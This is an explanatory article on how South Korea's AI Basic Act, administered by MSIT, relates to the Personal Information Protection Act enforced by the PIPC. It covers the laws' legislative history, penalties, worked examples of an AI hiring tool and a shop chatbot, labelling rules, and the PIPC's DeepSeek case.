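# South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission and the AI Basic Act

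## Two laws and two regulators

South Korea regulates artificial intelligence (AI) under two statutes, each with its own regulator. The Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually shortened to the AI Basic Act or AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers it. The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) dates from 2011 and governs the handling of personal data, including by AI systems. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection authority, enforces it. Many products fall under both laws, such as a chatbot that keeps its users' conversations or software that scores job applicants.

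Article 1 of the AI Basic Act, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), aims both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. Article 1 of PIPA, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), aims only to protect the freedom, rights and dignity of individuals. The laws also regulate different parties. The AI Basic Act places its duties on "AI business operators", meaning anyone who develops and provides AI or offers products or services that use it. PIPA holds the data controller responsible, meaning the body that decides to process personal data.

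### What each regulator may investigate and order

MSIT's powers come from Article 40 of the AI Basic Act. A client note on the Act's passage by the law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), lists the duties the ministry may investigate: marking AI-generated output, managing the risks of very large AI systems, and taking safety measures for "high-impact" AI, which may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The list does not include whether a company collected personal data lawfully. The ministry can open an investigation when it finds or suspects a breach, or when someone reports one. Officials may then inspect premises, examine business records and compel an operator to hand over data, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. If they confirm a breach, MSIT can order the operator to stop or correct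 it.

The PIPC handles that question. Its supervision depends on whether personal data is involved, not on the type of technology. In 2023 and 2024 it inspected how AI service providers handled personal data, and recommended that they better protect the data in their training sets and tell users more clearly that staff may review what they type (Chung, Han and colleagues of Kim & Chang, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025). Its 2025 work plan, summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum, included on-site inspections of AI agents and a review of AI services in law and human resources. In February 2025 the PIPC announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It can also issue corrective orders and fine companies in proportion to their turnover.

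### How the PIPC came to supervise AI first

The PIPC was doing this work well before the AI Basic Act existed. On 3 August 2023, it published a policy direction on the safe use of personal information in the age of AI. The accompanying press release, *신뢰 기반 인공지능 데이터 규범, 첫 발 떼다* (2023), presented the policy as a guide to interpreting and applying the existing PIPA. The PIPC asked for no new powers over AI as such. It divided the life of an AI service into four stages (planning, data collection, training and operation) and explained what PIPA required at each.

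The policy also provided for a dedicated AI privacy team, due to open in October 2023, that would give companies legal interpretations case by case. Under a "prior adequacy review", a company unsure whether its planned service was lawful could apply to the PIPC, and the two would work out a way to comply, in principle within 60 days. If the company then did what they had agreed, the PIPC would not sanction it unless circumstances changed.

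Both were based on what the PIPC called principle-based regulation, in which officials apply general principles to each case instead of detailed rules that technology soon makes outdated. Ko Haksoo, the chairman at the time, argued in the press release that practical efforts to minimise privacy harm mattered more than pursuing "zero risk". In July 2024, he told the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea that PIPA "was made during the analog era" and that regulators had no choice but to move from rules to principles, as Cho reported in *Amcham hosts discussion on privacy policies in AI era*.

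In its 2023 policy, the PIPC promised more detail on how its principles applied to six subjects: publicly available data, unstructured data such as images and speech, biometrics, synthetic data, mobile cameras and transparency. According to Chung and colleagues, it had published guidelines on all six by 2025. Companies building AI in South Korea therefore already had a regulator that published guidance and carried out inspections while the National Assembly was still debating its AI bills.

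### From nineteen bills to one Act

MSIT's project was older than the PIPC's policy but moved more slowly. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces the project to a government AI strategy of December 2019. Members of the 2020–2024 National Assembly introduced eleven bills, which a subcommittee merged in February 2023. The merged bill then stalled over its principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups criticized that clause, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

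The next Assembly started again with nineteen bills. Shin & Kim attribute five to the then-ruling party, twelve to the opposition and two to members of both. The Future of Privacy Forum counts twenty bills, but the OECD's entry for the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also has nineteen. The Assembly's science and ICT committee combined them on 26 November 2024 and dropped the "allow first" clause. Park records that when the combined bill came before the judiciary committee on 17 December, its chairman said the Assembly should pass it and fix any unfinished parts by amendment. The plenary passed the bill on 26 December 2024.

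The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025, so some English-language accounts date it to that month, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. In September 2025, MSIT released a first draft of the enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in the details a Korean statute leaves open. The government issued the final version on 21 January 2026, one day before companies had to comply. The Assembly had already amended the Act once, on 30 December 2025. Parts of that amendment took effect with the Act, and Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the date for the rest.

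In Park's account, MSIT chose a single law for all industries partly to enlarge its own authority while government agencies competed for jurisdiction over AI. MSIT had absorbed the country's former telecommunications regulator, and AI policy went to the part of the ministry descended from it. Park is not a neutral observer. He advised MSIT against the European model in 2021 and later served on the presidential committee that called for changes to the Act. If he is right, it would not be surprising for the ministry's bill to omit another agency's role, though this is an inference.

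A search found no opinion from the PIPC on the bills or the draft enforcement decree, though it may have given one. The National Human Rights Commission, by contrast, published its recommendation on the bill in 2023, objected in 2025 to postponing the Act, and proposed changes to the draft decree that December.

### Article 5 and the missing cross-reference

No article heading in the AI Basic Act mentions PIPA or the PIPC, according to the official table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which includes the latest amendment. One heading, "Relationship to other statutes" (Article 5), concerns other laws but names none.

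The operative provisions on transparency, safety and high-impact AI, Articles 31 to 35, also contain no reference to PIPA or its regulator in Park's translation. The omission is more telling in Article 2, which cites nine statutes in CSET's translation to define the areas in which AI counts as high-impact. These include the Energy Act, the Medical Devices Act, the Traffic Safety Act and the Drinking Water Management Act. The article does not cite PIPA, even though one of the areas is the use of biometric information in criminal investigations and the Act describes biometric information as a type of personal information.

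Article 5 appears from its title to be a general clause on other statutes. Such a clause ordinarily decides which rule yields when two rules conflict. It does not divide work between two authorities, and it has no effect where a company can obey both laws at once. Companies can do so in much of the overlap between the AI Basic Act and PIPA. For example, a company can label its chatbot's output as AI-generated, as the AI Basic Act requires, and also have a lawful basis for storing the conversations, as PIPA requires. Both laws then apply in full, and each regulator enforces its own.

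The enforcement decree supports this view. Where the government wanted compliance with another law to count under the AI Basic Act, it made a specific exemption. Park lists digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships, whose operators are exempt from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sectors' laws. Data protection is not on that list, so a company that complies fully with PIPA gets no comparable relief from MSIT.

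### Four readings of the relationship

Lawyers and scholars have drawn different conclusions from this silence. Chung and colleagues offer the simplest, writing that the AI Basic Act relies on the existing PIPA rules for personal information and that the PIPC plays a key role in shaping those rules. This fits the text well, since the AI Basic Act has no data protection code of its own and PIPA must continue to supply one. It also fits the usual role of a "basic act" in Korean law. According to the drafting manual of the Ministry of Government Legislation, such an act can set out principles, basic duties and state plans for a whole field and leave the detail to separate statutes. The AI Basic Act doesn't match that role perfectly, because it contains concrete duties and fines, and PIPA predates it by more than a decade.

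It is safer to say that the AI Basic Act leaves PIPA undisturbed than that it relies on PIPA. An Act that strictly relied on PIPA would refer to it, and the provisions on operators' duties do not.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the Act "does not appear to address or acknowledge the PIPC's role", so that South Korea has two parallel AI regulators, MSIT in law and the PIPC in fact. The think tank worked from a machine translation of the original Act, though nothing in the later table of contents contradicts its reading. Companies do face two authorities with two sets of requirements, but the description understates the PIPC's legal authority. PIPA gives the PIPC the job of supervising personal data in AI, just as the AI Basic Act gives MSIT its own job. The PIPC has no mandate over AI that involves no personal data.

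A Korean article on administrative law, *인공지능 법제의 개인정보보호 거버넌스* ("Personal Information Protection Governance in Artificial Intelligence Legislation"), is harsher. It finds no explicit provision on data protection in the AI Basic Act and calls the relationship with PIPA unclear, with room for legal confusion. The comparison is with the European Union, whose AI Act expressly regulates its own relationship with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article proposes five repairs:

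- a provision in the AI Basic Act that defines its relationship with PIPA
- a new legal basis for processing training data
- more specific user-protection duties for operators of high-impact AI
- a rule on how the Act's impact assessment for high-impact AI relates to the privacy impact assessment
- formal cooperation between the PIPC and the presidential committee on AI

The first proposal makes sense only if Article 5 does not already achieve the same thing. Calling it "unclear" whether PIPA still applies to AI seems too strong, because nobody in this debate argues that the AI Basic Act displaced it. The criticism applies much better to the two impact assessments. An operator of a high-impact system that processes personal data may have to consider both, and a general clause on other statutes, such as Article 5, is poorly suited to deciding whether one assessment can replace the other.

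Hong Jong-hyun (2025) expects more practical problems in *인공지능기본법의 제정에 따른 개인정보보호법과의 관계에 대한 공법적 고찰*, a public-law study of the two Acts. Hong warns that the regulations may conflict, contradict or duplicate one another, and that agencies within one country sometimes dispute jurisdiction when they should cooperate. A clause like Article 5 could help with outright conflict but offers little against duplication, where both rules are valid and a company must satisfy each separately. Duplication looks like the likelier problem so far, since none of these analyses documents a case in which a company received contradictory orders under the two Korean laws.

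Hong's remedy also differs from the administrative-law article's, because he seeks improvements to PIPA. The Assembly has since taken a step in that direction by passing an AI special provision in August 2026. The provision gives companies a new route under PIPA to use personal data for AI development, as the PIPC announced in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). The AI Basic Act may change too, as MSIT has opened an early formal review of it, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

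### Penalties and the grace period

The two laws carry very different fines. The highest fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about US$21,000. Shin & Kim identify three violations that can lead to it: not telling users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, not appointing a domestic representative where a foreign operator must have one, and disobeying an MSIT order to stop or correct a breach. An operator that fails to label AI-generated output, or neglects the safety measures for high-impact AI, faces a fine only if MSIT investigates and issues an order and the operator disobeys it.

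When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree for comment in late 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. During that time, investigations will be limited to cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Counted from the day the Act took effect, the minimum grace period runs to 22 January 2027, but the Act's duties have applied since January 2026.

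MSIT's promise covers only its own Act. PIPA's fines depend on turnover, and their ceiling rose on 11 September 2026, in the middle of the grace period. CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing from a regulatory newsletter, reports that the earlier 3% tier remains and that the PIPC can now fine up to 10% of total annual turnover in the most serious cases. The higher tier applies to repeated serious violations within three years, a single incident affecting at least 10 million people, or blatant disregard of an earlier corrective order. The amendment also makes the chief executive ultimately responsible for data protection. Documented spending on privacy can reduce a penalty if the violation was neither intentional nor grossly negligent. These figures come from the newsletter's summary, not the text of the statute.

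If they are right, penalties under PIPA can be far larger than fines under the AI Basic Act. For a company with an annual turnover of 1 trillion won, a single fine under the AI Basic Act can be at most 30 million won. A PIPA penalty at 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times as much, and one at 10% would be 100 billion won. Even a small business with a turnover of 1 billion won would reach the AI Basic Act's maximum at PIPA's 3% rate. A company whose AI product may breach both laws therefore risks a much larger penalty from the PIPC, which the AI Basic Act's duty provisions do not mention.

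## An AI hiring tool under both laws

Suppose a manufacturer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. It uses licensed software to score each application and rank the applicants. Recruiters interview the top 100 and hire 20. The company rejects the other 1,900 applicants without anyone there having read their applications. The AI Basic Act may apply to this tool because it is used to decide who gets an interview, and PIPA applies because job applications contain personal data.

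### Whether the tool is high-impact AI

A system counts as high-impact AI if it is used in an area listed in Article 2 and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. In CSET's translation, one area covers judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments".

The use of the AI matters, not the company's industry, as Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, points out in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a newspaper column on high-impact AI. A factory owner who screens applicants with AI falls under the employment area. Because the Act lists employment and loans only as examples, Lee thinks it could also cover promotions, staff appraisals and insurance underwriting.

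The two laws also overlap in another listed area, the analysis of biometric information for criminal investigations or arrests, because police software that matches faces necessarily handles personal data. Software that analyses faces in a job interview falls outside that area but can still qualify under the employment area.

Under MSIT's guideline, a listed use is not enough by itself, and the company also judges how serious the effects could be. Lee lists the factors as the reach, severity and frequency of the risk, the consequences of a malfunction, and how much people actually intervene. For decisions about individuals, Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights and whether the person can recover from the harm. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), companies were also to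 consider a system's benefits and social acceptability under the 2025 draft of the guideline.

Lee contrasts software that corrects typing errors in a CV, which only assists a recruiter, with software that ranks applicants, which in effect picks who fails. Human review can still take a ranking tool out of the high-impact category. Under the guideline, as Eichen describes it, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if that person approves the output without examining it.

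The manufacturer's recruiters choose among the 100 interviewees, but nobody reviews the 1,900 rejections, so the tool is very probably high-impact AI. If another employer used the same software but had recruiters read all 2,000 applications and let them overrule the scores, it would have a good argument that its use is not high-impact. A vendor therefore cannot decide for all its customers at once whether the tool is high-impact.

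### Reviewing the tool before launch

Article 33 requires AI business operators to check whether an AI product or service is high-impact before they provide it. Lee advises companies to keep a record of the check even if they conclude that the product or service is not high-impact, since they may otherwise be unable to prove that they checked. Failing to check may carry no separate penalty. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* includes Article 34, but not Article 33, in its list of duties whose breach MSIT may investigate. The larger risk is that a company wrongly decides its tool is not high-impact and so never takes the measures in Article 34.

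A company that is still unsure can ask MSIT to confirm the tool's status. The ministry opened an online channel for these requests when the Act took effect, but it expects companies to review the tool themselves first. Applicants submit a description of the product and an overview of its training data. The draft enforcement decree gave MSIT 30 days to reply, with one possible 30-day extension. According to CCIA (2025), a technology trade association that commented on the draft, a company that disagreed would have ten days to request a second assessment, which could take another 30 days. CCIA asked for companies to be protected from liability if they make a reasonable judgement and launch while they wait.

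Eichen describes MSIT's confirmation as administrative guidance that does not bind a court. The confirmation also settles nothing under PIPA, which does not use the category of high-impact AI.

### Which company owes the duties

Among AI business operators, the AI Basic Act distinguishes developers from deployers. Deployers build their products or services on a developer's AI. The software vendor in the example is a developer. The manufacturer is harder to classify because it receives an AI product from the vendor but does not sell one. It therefore appears to be a "user", and users fall outside the Act's duties, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

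Lee assumes that employers can be covered and advises those that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the vendor's assessment and supporting documents. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), by Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea, reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described the opposite reading at a seminar on 16 November 2026. A bank that screens loans with its own AI could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and is therefore neither a developer nor a deployer. Kang did not endorse this argument and called for clearer wording to rule it out.

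An employer could similarly argue that it offers applicants a job, not an AI service. The vendor would still have its duties as a developer, but the company that rejects applicants would have none. That result would be hard to reconcile with the decision to list employment, since applicants are the people at risk. Still, the word "provide" can be read this way.

An employer that counts as an operator may also become a developer. Eichen writes that, under MSIT's guidance, a company that builds a general-purpose AI model into a high-impact system takes on the duties of both a developer and a deployer.

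This problem does not arise under PIPA. The manufacturer decides to process the applications for its own recruitment, so it is the data controller whether or not it "provides" AI.

### What Article 34 requires

The main duties of high-impact AI operators under Article 34 are to manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, ensure human supervision and keep records. MSIT's guidance splits the work between developer and deployer. For a hiring tool, the vendor would look for bias from the training data or design, while the employer would look for problems that arise with its own applicants and update its plan as complaints came in.

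The explanation plan must cover the result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The vendor documents how the system works. The employer decides who receives an explanation, when and how, and publishes the procedure.

The duty to protect users overlaps with the PIPC's remit. According to Eichen's summary of the guidance, developers must ensure that they collected data lawfully and with consent. Deployers must review the developers' data practices, tell users what data the system processes, and let them object to decisions. MSIT therefore has a reason to look at data handling when it examines a high-impact tool, even though it does not enforce PIPA. The guidance's reference to consent is narrower than PIPA, which recognises other grounds for processing. The guidance is not legally binding, so a company with another valid ground should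 not need consent as well.

The employer needs supervisors who can pause or override the tool. It must keep records of its measures for five years and post their main points, with the supervisor's name and contact details, on its website or premises. An employer that has not materially changed the software can adopt the vendor's measures for the first three duties, though Eichen thinks it must still tailor them to its own use. The employer itself remains responsible for supervision and records.

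### What PIPA requires of the same tool

The manufacturer first needs a lawful basis for processing the applications. Article 15 of PIPA offers several, including consent, carrying out steps that a person requests before entering a contract, and legitimate interests that clearly override the person's rights. An employer can plausibly argue that assessing an application is a step the applicant requested.

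Article 37-2 gives applicants rights over automated decisions. Since 15 March 2024, people have been able to refuse or demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, if a fully automated system made it by processing their personal data. The law firm Hwawoo sets out these rights in a 2024 client note on the PIPC's draft standards, which the PIPC opened for comment on 17 May 2024. The draft standards include detailed steps for handling refusals and requests for an explanation or review. Data controllers must also publish their criteria and procedures for automated decisions in a form that people can easily understand, as Chung and colleagues explain.

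The right to refuse under Article 37-2 does not apply if the decision rests on consent, a legal requirement or a contract, including steps requested before the contract. An employer that relies on one of these grounds has to explain an automated rejection on request, but does not have to withdraw it. If the employer relies on legitimate interests instead, the applicant can also refuse the decision.

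The table compares the two sets of duties, assuming that the manufacturer counts as an operator and the tool as high-impact AI.

| Subject | AI Basic Act | PIPA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A plan for explaining results, main criteria and training data | An explanation of an automated decision on request | Similar content, but PIPA gives each applicant a right |
| Publication | Main points of the risk, explanation and protection measures, and a supervisor's contact details | Criteria and procedures for automated decisions, and how they use personal data | One web page could serve both laws |
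| Objection | A way for users to object, under MSIT's guidance | Refusal, with exceptions, or a request for review | PIPA's right is firmer but covers only automated decisions |
| Human role | Supervision of the tool | No general duty to supervise, but human involvement can take a decision outside Article 37-2 | Different purposes |
| Applicants' data | Lawful collection and security, under MSIT's guidance | A lawful basis, security, and deletion when the data is no longer needed | PIPA sets the binding rules |
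| Records | Evidence of safety measures for five years | No matching rule in Article 37-2 | Compatible if the evidence leaves out applicants' data |

The laws differ most in whom they protect. The AI Basic Act mainly protects "users", and the user of a hiring tool may be the employer. Article 3 entitles people affected by AI to a clear explanation of its results, where technically and reasonably feasible. However, the Korea Legislation Research Institute's table of contents gives Article 3's official heading as "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities", and DLA Piper does not include the article among the duties that MSIT may investigate. A rejected applicant probably has a stronger claim under PIPA, which protects data subjects directly.

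### When a person signs off

If a recruiter approves the 1,900 rejections before the company sends them but reads none of the applications, the tool probably remains high-impact AI. Lee argues that a human name in the approval box is weak evidence against seriousness if the recruiter simply copies the ranking. A process with only an "approve" button may even document that the review was a formality.

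Article 37-2 is less certain to apply, because it covers only fully automated decisions. In an April 2024 product update, Jobda, a South Korean recruitment platform with an AI aptitude test, added text to its privacy notices saying that applicants cannot demand an explanation of an automated decision if a human was involved. This is Jobda's reading of the law, not the PIPC's, and its description of the update does not specify how much the human must do. The same update let employers include applicants' test results in rejection notices.

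Under a stricter reading, human involvement would count only if the person had real influence on the decision. A recruiter who approves 1,900 rejections without reading them would not meet that standard, so Article 37-2 would still apply. This reading would bring PIPA closer to MSIT's test and prevent companies from avoiding the article by having someone simply click to approve the tool's results. A search found no PIPC decision that applies either reading to a hiring tool.

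If Jobda's broad reading is right, a nominal human sign-off removes the applicant's rights under Article 37-2 of PIPA, but the operator keeps all its duties under Article 34 of the AI Basic Act. A thorough human review would probably take the tool outside both articles. The rest of PIPA, including the requirement for a lawful basis, would apply in either case.

Many employers will fall between these cases. A recruiter may read each application with the AI score on the same screen and occasionally overrule the score. Kang pointed out that companies must then work out how much the score influenced the result, and that the criteria for doing so need to be clearer. How often recruiters depart from the ranking would be useful evidence. If they never do so across 2,000 applications, it is hard to argue that their review matters.

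### Two impact assessments

Under Article 35 of the AI Basic Act, operators need only try to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights, but government agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed seven items for the assessment to cover, including the affected groups, the rights at stake, measures to prevent or compensate for harm, and a plan for improvements. The ministry used job seekers as an example of an affected group and sex discrimination in hiring as an example of harm.

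The amendment the National Assembly passed in December 2025 strengthened protection for "AI-vulnerable groups" in these assessments. A draft decree published in May 2026 added job seekers to those groups. Shin & Kim explain that the government was concerned about people with poor access to expensive, high-performance AI services, not people whom AI scores.

PIPA requires its own privacy impact assessment under Article 33. Public institutions must carry one out for files of personal data that meet thresholds in PIPA's enforcement decree. Private companies need only make efforts to do so where there is a risk to privacy. The manufacturer could therefore lawfully complete neither assessment, provided it had made the required efforts. A public hospital with a large enough file would have to complete the privacy assessment, even if it never finished one under the AI Basic Act.

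The assessments also cover different risks. A privacy assessment could find that a company collected every CV lawfully and stored it securely, even though the tool gave women lower scores than men with the same experience. In that case, it would not cover the right to equality, which MSIT expects an assessment of a hiring tool to include. An assessment focused on discrimination could miss a security flaw in the applicant database.

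MSIT allows companies to reuse some existing work. Eichen names the fundamental rights assessment under the EU's AI Act and documentation for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and adds that MSIT is developing procedures to recognise specific frameworks. He does not mention PIPA's privacy assessment. *인공지능 법제의 개인정보보호 거버넌스* proposes that lawmakers clarify how the two assessments relate. Until they do, a company can reuse its findings on data in both but has no clear basis for substituting one for the other.

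### Whether compliance with PIPA counts

Article 26(5) of the draft decree contained a broader rule against duplication, under which an operator that had taken identical or similar measures under another law would count as having met the corresponding duties for high-impact AI. MSIT's announcement about the draft named only the Digital Medical Products Act as an example of such a law. MSIT reported that it had gathered views on the draft from several agencies, including the PIPC, but the announcement did not include the PIPC's view.

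A week after the Act took effect, Daeryun Law (2026) described the rule as part of the new system and named two qualifying laws, the Digital Medical Products Act and the Credit Information Act. The Credit Information Act goes beyond the four industries in Park's list of exemptions, and it matters for the comparison with hiring because the AI Basic Act puts employment and loans in the same area. A lender can cite this law on personal credit data, which Daeryun expects MSIT to accept, but none of these accounts names an equivalent for employers.

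Daeryun introduced the two laws with "such as", so PIPA could still qualify. If it does, the manufacturer might use its procedure for explaining automated decisions to meet part of the explanation duty in Article 34. It would still need measures for matters that PIPA does not cover, such as supervising the tool. A decree under the AI Basic Act can relax duties under that Act, but not those under PIPA.

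### The PIPC's record on hiring and the confusion among companies

A search found no published results from the PIPC's planned 2025 review of AI-based human resources services, and no PIPC statement on how hiring tools fit under the AI Basic Act.

Recruitment platforms came under scrutiny again in July 2026, when the government included them in its evaluation of privacy policies. In *이력서·연봉 정보 쌓인 HR 플랫폼, 개인정보 관리 시험대 올랐다* (ZDNet Korea, 2026), Park Seo-rin linked the decision to the CVs and salary details these companies hold. Some platforms had suffered repeated data leaks, and there were concerns that mergers could move applicants' data abroad. The evaluation can show whether a platform explains its data handling properly, but it does not test whether a ranking is fair.

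MSIT has supported guidance on the technical side of hiring AI but left privacy to others. TTA's *2024 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서* (2024), a guide to trustworthy hiring AI from a telecommunications standards body, covers technical reliability. For data protection, it refers developers to other sources, including a self-checklist on AI and personal information.

At the November 2026 seminar, Kang also asked how the high-impact category applies to human resources work other than hiring. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that fall outside the category but could still harm consumers. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service argued at the same event that the AI Basic Act does not adequately address compensation for people harmed by AI. Jeong said lawmakers should discuss how to connect the Act to existing liability rules and insurance, and should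 assess the social and economic effects of any new regulation before adopting it.

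## A generative AI chatbot under both laws

Suppose an online furniture shop adds a chatbot to its website, using a language model it rents from a foreign developer. The chatbot answers customers' questions and makes pictures of sofas in their living rooms, and the shop stores the conversations.

Both laws require the shop to be transparent, but about different things. Under Article 31 of the AI Basic Act, it must tell customers that they are using AI and that the text and pictures come from AI. Under PIPA, it must tell them what personal data it collects, why, and where the data goes. Complying with one law doesn't satisfy the other, so even if the shop labels every picture correctly, it must still tell customers if it sends their conversations abroad.

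### How Article 31 works

Before customers use the chatbot, the shop must notify them that it runs on generative AI. The notice can appear in the terms of use or on the screen, according to Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026). The shop must also label the chatbot's output as AI-generated. Article 23 of the final enforcement decree lets a company choose between a label that people can perceive and one that only machines can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. If the label is only machine-readable, the company must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that the output is AI-generated.

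A stricter rule covers sound, images and video that are hard to tell from reality. Users must be able to recognise clearly that these come from AI, and the company must consider its main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances.

MSIT's transparency guideline gives the practical details. The ministry released a revised version on 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*. Inside a chat window, a notice at the start or a permanent logo is enough, but once a customer downloads or shares the output, the file itself needs a label.

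| Exported output | Accepted labels |
|---|---|
| Text | A note in the document header or metadata, or in the comments for computer code |
| Image | A visible logo, or a digital watermark or metadata |
| Video | A logo or an opening notice, or a digital watermark or metadata |
| Audio | A short statement at the start, or an audio watermark or metadata |
| Realistic deepfake | Only a label people can perceive, shown throughout playback if it is a video |

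The methods for labeling text are designed for files. When a customer copies a paragraph out of the chat window, no header or metadata is copied with it, so the label is probably lost.

Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* says deepfakes must always be clearly labelled. But artistic and creative works have some leeway in how they display the notice. A film, for example, can show it separately from the main content so that it does not spoil the viewing.

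These duties fall on the company that delivers the AI service to its end users. The shop is easier to classify than the employer with a hiring tool, because its customers use the chatbot themselves. Shin & Kim classify game companies with AI characters the same way. A customer who posts the sofa picture online is only a user and has no duty to label it. Shin & Kim also note that the law currently gives no basis for penalising someone outside the AI business who removes a label during distribution. A bill before the National Assembly would place labelling duties on those who publish advertisements.

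In the 2026 paper *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, Jeong Ju-yeon of Startup Alliance, a South Korean start-up support body, collects the industry's complaints about the labelling duty. Companies ask what counts as AI-generated when AI only edits or converts a person's work, whether labels survive distribution, and who is responsible if they don't. Jeong accepts the purpose of the duty but warns that it could become a formality. Text is easy to copy and labels are easy to remove, which supports this worry. MSIT makes only a modest claim for watermarks, calling them a "minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes.

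### The PIPC's guidelines on generative AI

On 6 August 2025, the PIPC published guidelines on processing personal data to develop and use generative AI. They explain how PIPA applies at four stages, which Shin & Kim summarised in a client note that month.

When setting a chatbot's purpose, a company defines what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, then finds a lawful basis for using the personal data it needs. The PIPC accepts legitimate interests as a basis for training on publicly available personal data, so a developer does not necessarily need consent from everyone named on a web page. However, the developer's interest must clearly override theirs. Data that a company already holds about its users can require a different basis.

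**Strategy.** The company decides whether to rent a commercial model, adapt a publicly available one or build its own. In each case it should include privacy protection in the design from the start. The PIPC recommends a privacy impact assessment if the project involves large amounts of personal data or sensitive data. The assessment should follow the data from collection to the model's output.

**Training and development.** Generative models can reproduce their training data or infer sensitive facts about people. Developers should therefore leave out content whose publishers have expressly refused scraping, and delete, pseudonymise or anonymise sensitive information before training. The guidelines also recommend fine-tuning the model for safety, protecting it against attacks and filtering its inputs and outputs.

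**Deployment and management.** Before launch, the company tests the system's accuracy and stability under real conditions and publishes an acceptable use policy. Afterwards, it gives people a way to report bad output and handles their requests under PIPA, including those about automated decisions. It should also explain how it processes data, for example in a privacy policy and an FAQ.

The furniture shop would do little at the third stage, since the developer trained the model. It still has to decide what customer data reaches the developer and tell its customers about the transfer.

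### What the inspections found

After its 2023 and 2024 inspections, the PIPC recommended clearer notices that people may review users' conversations. A label saying "AI" cannot replace these notices, because someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine may still not expect a person to read the conversation. One of the inspections covered six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and took about five months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

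In June 2024, the PIPC reviewed four AI applications: SK Telecom's assistant A. (pronounced "A-dot"), the photo app Snow, the translator DeepL and the medical AI company VUNO. Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators* reports that SK Telecom's assistant, which summarises and interprets phone calls, kept no access logs for the system that stored the transcripts. The PIPC recommended that SK Telecom correct this. Without logs, the company would struggle to find out who had opened a transcript.

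### Whether the PIPC has a position on labelling

A search found no PIPC statement on whether or how companies should label AI-generated output under Article 31. The PIPC's published positions on transparency concern personal data.

The PIPC came closest to addressing labelling in December 2024, before the Act passed, with a voluntary model for managing privacy risks in AI. As Shin & Kim describe it, the model lists malicious synthetic content as a risk to the people it depicts, and suggests that companies find ways to trace source data and detect synthetic content. A watermark could help with detection, but the PIPC did not set a labelling rule or comment on MSIT's.

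On 13 January 2026, nine days before Article 31 took effect, the PIPC posted an item on its *Latest Photo News* page about how users can opt out of having their data used to train ChatGPT and Gemini. In May it published a guide to help generative AI users manage their personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Publishes 'Personal Information Protection Guide'*. When the PIPC (2026) presented its AI policy work to foreign data protection authorities that summer, it named the risk model, the generative AI guidelines, a trial of AI that detects phone scams, and the AI special provision.

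### The DeepSeek case

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The PIPC soon began asking questions, and DeepSeek withdrew the app from local app stores on the evening of 15 February. The suspension was formally voluntary, but Fortune (2025) reported that the PIPC had recommended it because bringing the app into line with the law "would inevitably take a significant amount of time". DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not sufficiently considered South Korean privacy law.

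The suspension stopped only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, according to Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. The PIPC thought a complete ban could be controversial before it had officially determined DeepSeek's liability.

The PIPC announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives the PIPC's estimate that this may have affected about 1.5 million users, and also gives a figure of roughly 50,000 users a day. The estimate equals 50,000 users a day for 30 days, so it may count returning users more than once.

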